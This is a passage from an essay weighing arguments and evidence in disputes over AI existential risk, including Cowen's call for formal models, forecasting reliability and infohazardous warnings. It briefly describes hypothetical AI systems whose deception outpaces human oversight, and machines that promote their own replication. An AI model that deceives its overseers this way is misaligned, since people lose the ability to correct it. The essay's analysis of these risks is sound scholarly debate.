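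Sotala's rule is to break off a debate once it reaches a difference like this, unless something important depends on it. If a particular piece of evidence would settle the question, the two people should get it. But an intuition built over many years comes from experiences that its holder has mostly forgotten. He guessed that an overview of the evidence for just one of the intuitions would take at least a hundred pages, and that exchanging such overviews might only make both people more certain.

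Sotala mentioned Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute as one that might be too important to drop. In such cases, he suggested that both people lower their confidence, then spend a few weeks collecting evidence for both views. Half the time, they should interpret a new case from their opponent's point of view before their own. Participants in the adversarial collaboration were asked to do something similar, and the gap between them hardly closed. But they were forecasting events, whereas Sotala wanted people to re-examine the experiences behind their intuitions, which nobody seems to have tried on this scale.

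Sotala thought his friend had probably been right more often in their past disagreements, so he lowered his confidence. He knew mathematics and computer science, where general models often work, while she drew on medicine and biology, where they often don't. But he couldn't judge whose background was more relevant without already knowing how widely general models work, which was the original question. An onlooker has the same trouble when an engineer says future systems will be like present ones and a philosopher says they won't.

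### Cowen's demand

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted people worried about AI risk to write their argument down as a model that others could examine. In April 2023 he responded to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who put the probability of doom above 80% and argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and asked why nobody had applied one here.

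The next month he repeated the demand on the podcast EconTalk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that for COVID and climate change, people can look at models, decide whether they like them, and test them against data. After about twenty years of serious discussion of AI risk, he said, "there isn't a single model done."

One reader of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge* imagined asking for such a model ten million years ago, to support a warning that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees weren't killing sloths, so there was no trend in deaths to extrapolate. The warning would have been true, but no data could have supported it in time. However, someone could have told an equally speculative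 story about almost any other animal, and it would have been wrong.

Another reader built a small model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. He sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". A third said that any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", the title of a lecture by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Cowen himself had invoked Hayek in March when he wrote that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology. If Cowen was right, it is hard to see how a model could have satisfied him.

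Models can still help show what an argument depends on. One reader compared two systems that improve themselves. In the computer game *Factorio*, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover the available ore. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, can process its own code to make itself more efficient, but the gains soon run out. A system that improves by 10% each round doubles in about seven rounds, but if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over rapid self-improvement was partly about which of these systems AI would resemble, and settling that would require measuring the gains.

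*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which some machines distort production to make more machines instead of things people want. If AI systems aren't perfectly transparent, these self-promoting machines displace the useful ones, and the only stable competitive outcome leaves people with catastrophically little to consume. By October 2023, a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had welcomed the model with the words "we finally have a model of some of these claims".

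The model helps because it makes transparency a condition that researchers can investigate. It doesn't show how transparent real AI systems will be, and it doesn't seem to have changed the blog's outlook. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (March 2026) still described the selection pressures on AI as "relatively benign", except those from military buyers, who may want systems that are good at killing. Even for those systems, it predicted that militaries would demand obedience and that the danger would come from the people giving the orders.

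Publishing such models is also difficult. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI* (2025), the economist Jakub Growiec describes trying to publish a paper that he and Klaus Prettner had written on the economics of extinction risk. Seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. When another journal did send it out, a referee complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replied that nobody can measure how often humanity has gone extinct after losing control of a superhuman AI. His main argument also didn't need a precise figure, since in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction justified spending more to reduce it. This is only the rejected author's side, but it suggests that a lack of published models doesn't necessarily mean nobody has tried.

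Climate science took a long time to meet Cowen's standard. Nielsen points out that in the early twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the toy-model stage, and that this stage may be harder to get past than it was in climate science, because a system cleverer than people could do something decisive that nobody can predict.

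### Safe until shown otherwise?

The sceptics have no tested model of how people will stay in control of superhuman AI either. In a March 2023 post, Cowen wrote that the future is radically uncertain and that people should "take the plunge". He also argued against trusting the worriers' feelings, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, and so people who discuss the risk at length tend to become more pessimistic. That may well happen, but people can also dismiss a disaster too quickly because nothing like it has happened before.

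Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect that it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, people wouldn't know what it was going to do, but they wouldn't conclude that it was harmless. Past cases don't help much, because people can choose whichever ones they like. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming has killed everyone, but by Alexander's count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times.

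Alexander also said that someone in total ignorance about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule doesn't work for the starship. The aliens might kill everyone, or buy some uranium and leave, or have died long ago, and giving each of these a 50% chance would total 150%. Ignorance supports neither Cowen's confidence nor a 50% estimate, so both men need reasons based on what they know about AI.

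A reader of Astral Codex Ten called the dispute over who has to provide those reasons "null hypothesis football". One side assumes there is no risk until somebody demonstrates it, and the other assumes there is a risk until somebody demonstrates safety. Forecasting records can't settle this, because it depends partly on values. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* makes a similar point about philosophy, where some intuitions express how compelling a principle seems and don't predict anything. Whether a 1% chance of extinction is acceptable also depends partly on values, as does how much freedom to give up for safety. Freedom mattered to Cowen, who thought the worriers were too willing to empower the state over a risk that is far from certain, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023).

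### Are the estimates good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean acting too late. But they point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much time on the risk of an alien invasion, for example.

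Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of distant, rare or unique events that aren't purely physical. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, which has no past cases and no established theory. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and they can't show that their judgement is good because nobody will be able to score their forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on such a judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

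*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that giving numbers makes people accountable, because others can track who consistently predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to collect forecasts about the next few years, but a much weaker reason to collect forecasts about extinction.

A stronger reply is that a government which declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. Suppose a safety rule would cost 0.1% of what a catastrophe would destroy, and would reduce the chance of one by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if

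probability × 0.1 > 0.001

which means a probability above 1%. An official who rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk is below 1%, even if she refuses to name a figure. Five of the six answers in the table are above 1%, so our two legislators could both support this rule without agreeing on the weights. If the rule cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 10%. Only two of the six answers are above that, so they would have to settle their disagreement.

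Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the reduction of a tenth is also a guess. They also argued that restrictive policies would probably increase existential risk, in which case a higher estimate of the danger would be no reason to adopt them. But Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of this if the forecasts are so unreliable. He thought uncertainty didn't clearly favour either restricting AI or leaving it alone.

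Their own advice was to choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and, on balance, help even if the risk is negligible. Englander approved of this advice but thought it limited. For example, an official could require companies to report accidents, which would be useful whichever side is right. Their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology similarly favoured resilience, or making society better able to withstand harm from AI. But an expensive measure such as a long pause in training makes sense only if the risk is substantial, so a government that follows this advice in effect rejects a pause.

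### Warnings that are dangerous to explain

Onlookers often ask people worried about AI risk exactly how an AI could kill everyone. Nielsen thinks there may be cheap, easy technologies capable of ending humanity, which he calls recipes for ruin, and that superintelligence would help people find them much sooner. This worry doesn't require AI to escape human control.

Someone who knew of such a recipe would have trouble warning people about it. A vague description sounds like science fiction and is easy to dismiss, but one with enough detail to convince an expert might also help somebody use the recipe. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". Readers had to take his word for it. Even so, after McPhee published the remarks in a book,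 at least two people came up with plausible designs of their own.

This difficulty gives an onlooker a reason not to treat missing detail as proof that a danger is imaginary. But people with no real evidence could make the same excuse, so missing detail isn't evidence of danger either. Nielsen once discussed recipes for ruin at length with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thought it extremely unlikely that any exist. Neither could prove his view, and Nielsen attributed their disagreement to their different kinds of expertise and experience.

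Scientists have sometimes given a convincing warning anyway. In 2024, a group of them warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions. The group included researchers who had been working on mirror life and publicly abandoned the work. Other biologists could judge the warning from what they already knew about immune systems, without instructions for making the organism. Taylor could similarly have shown his design to a few people with security clearance, though everyone else would have had to trust them.

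Less of the argument about AI that pursues its own ends needs to be kept secret. People who worry about such an AI may have good reason not to publish the details of a weapon it could use. But explaining why training would give the AI a reason to use the weapon wouldn't help anyone make one.
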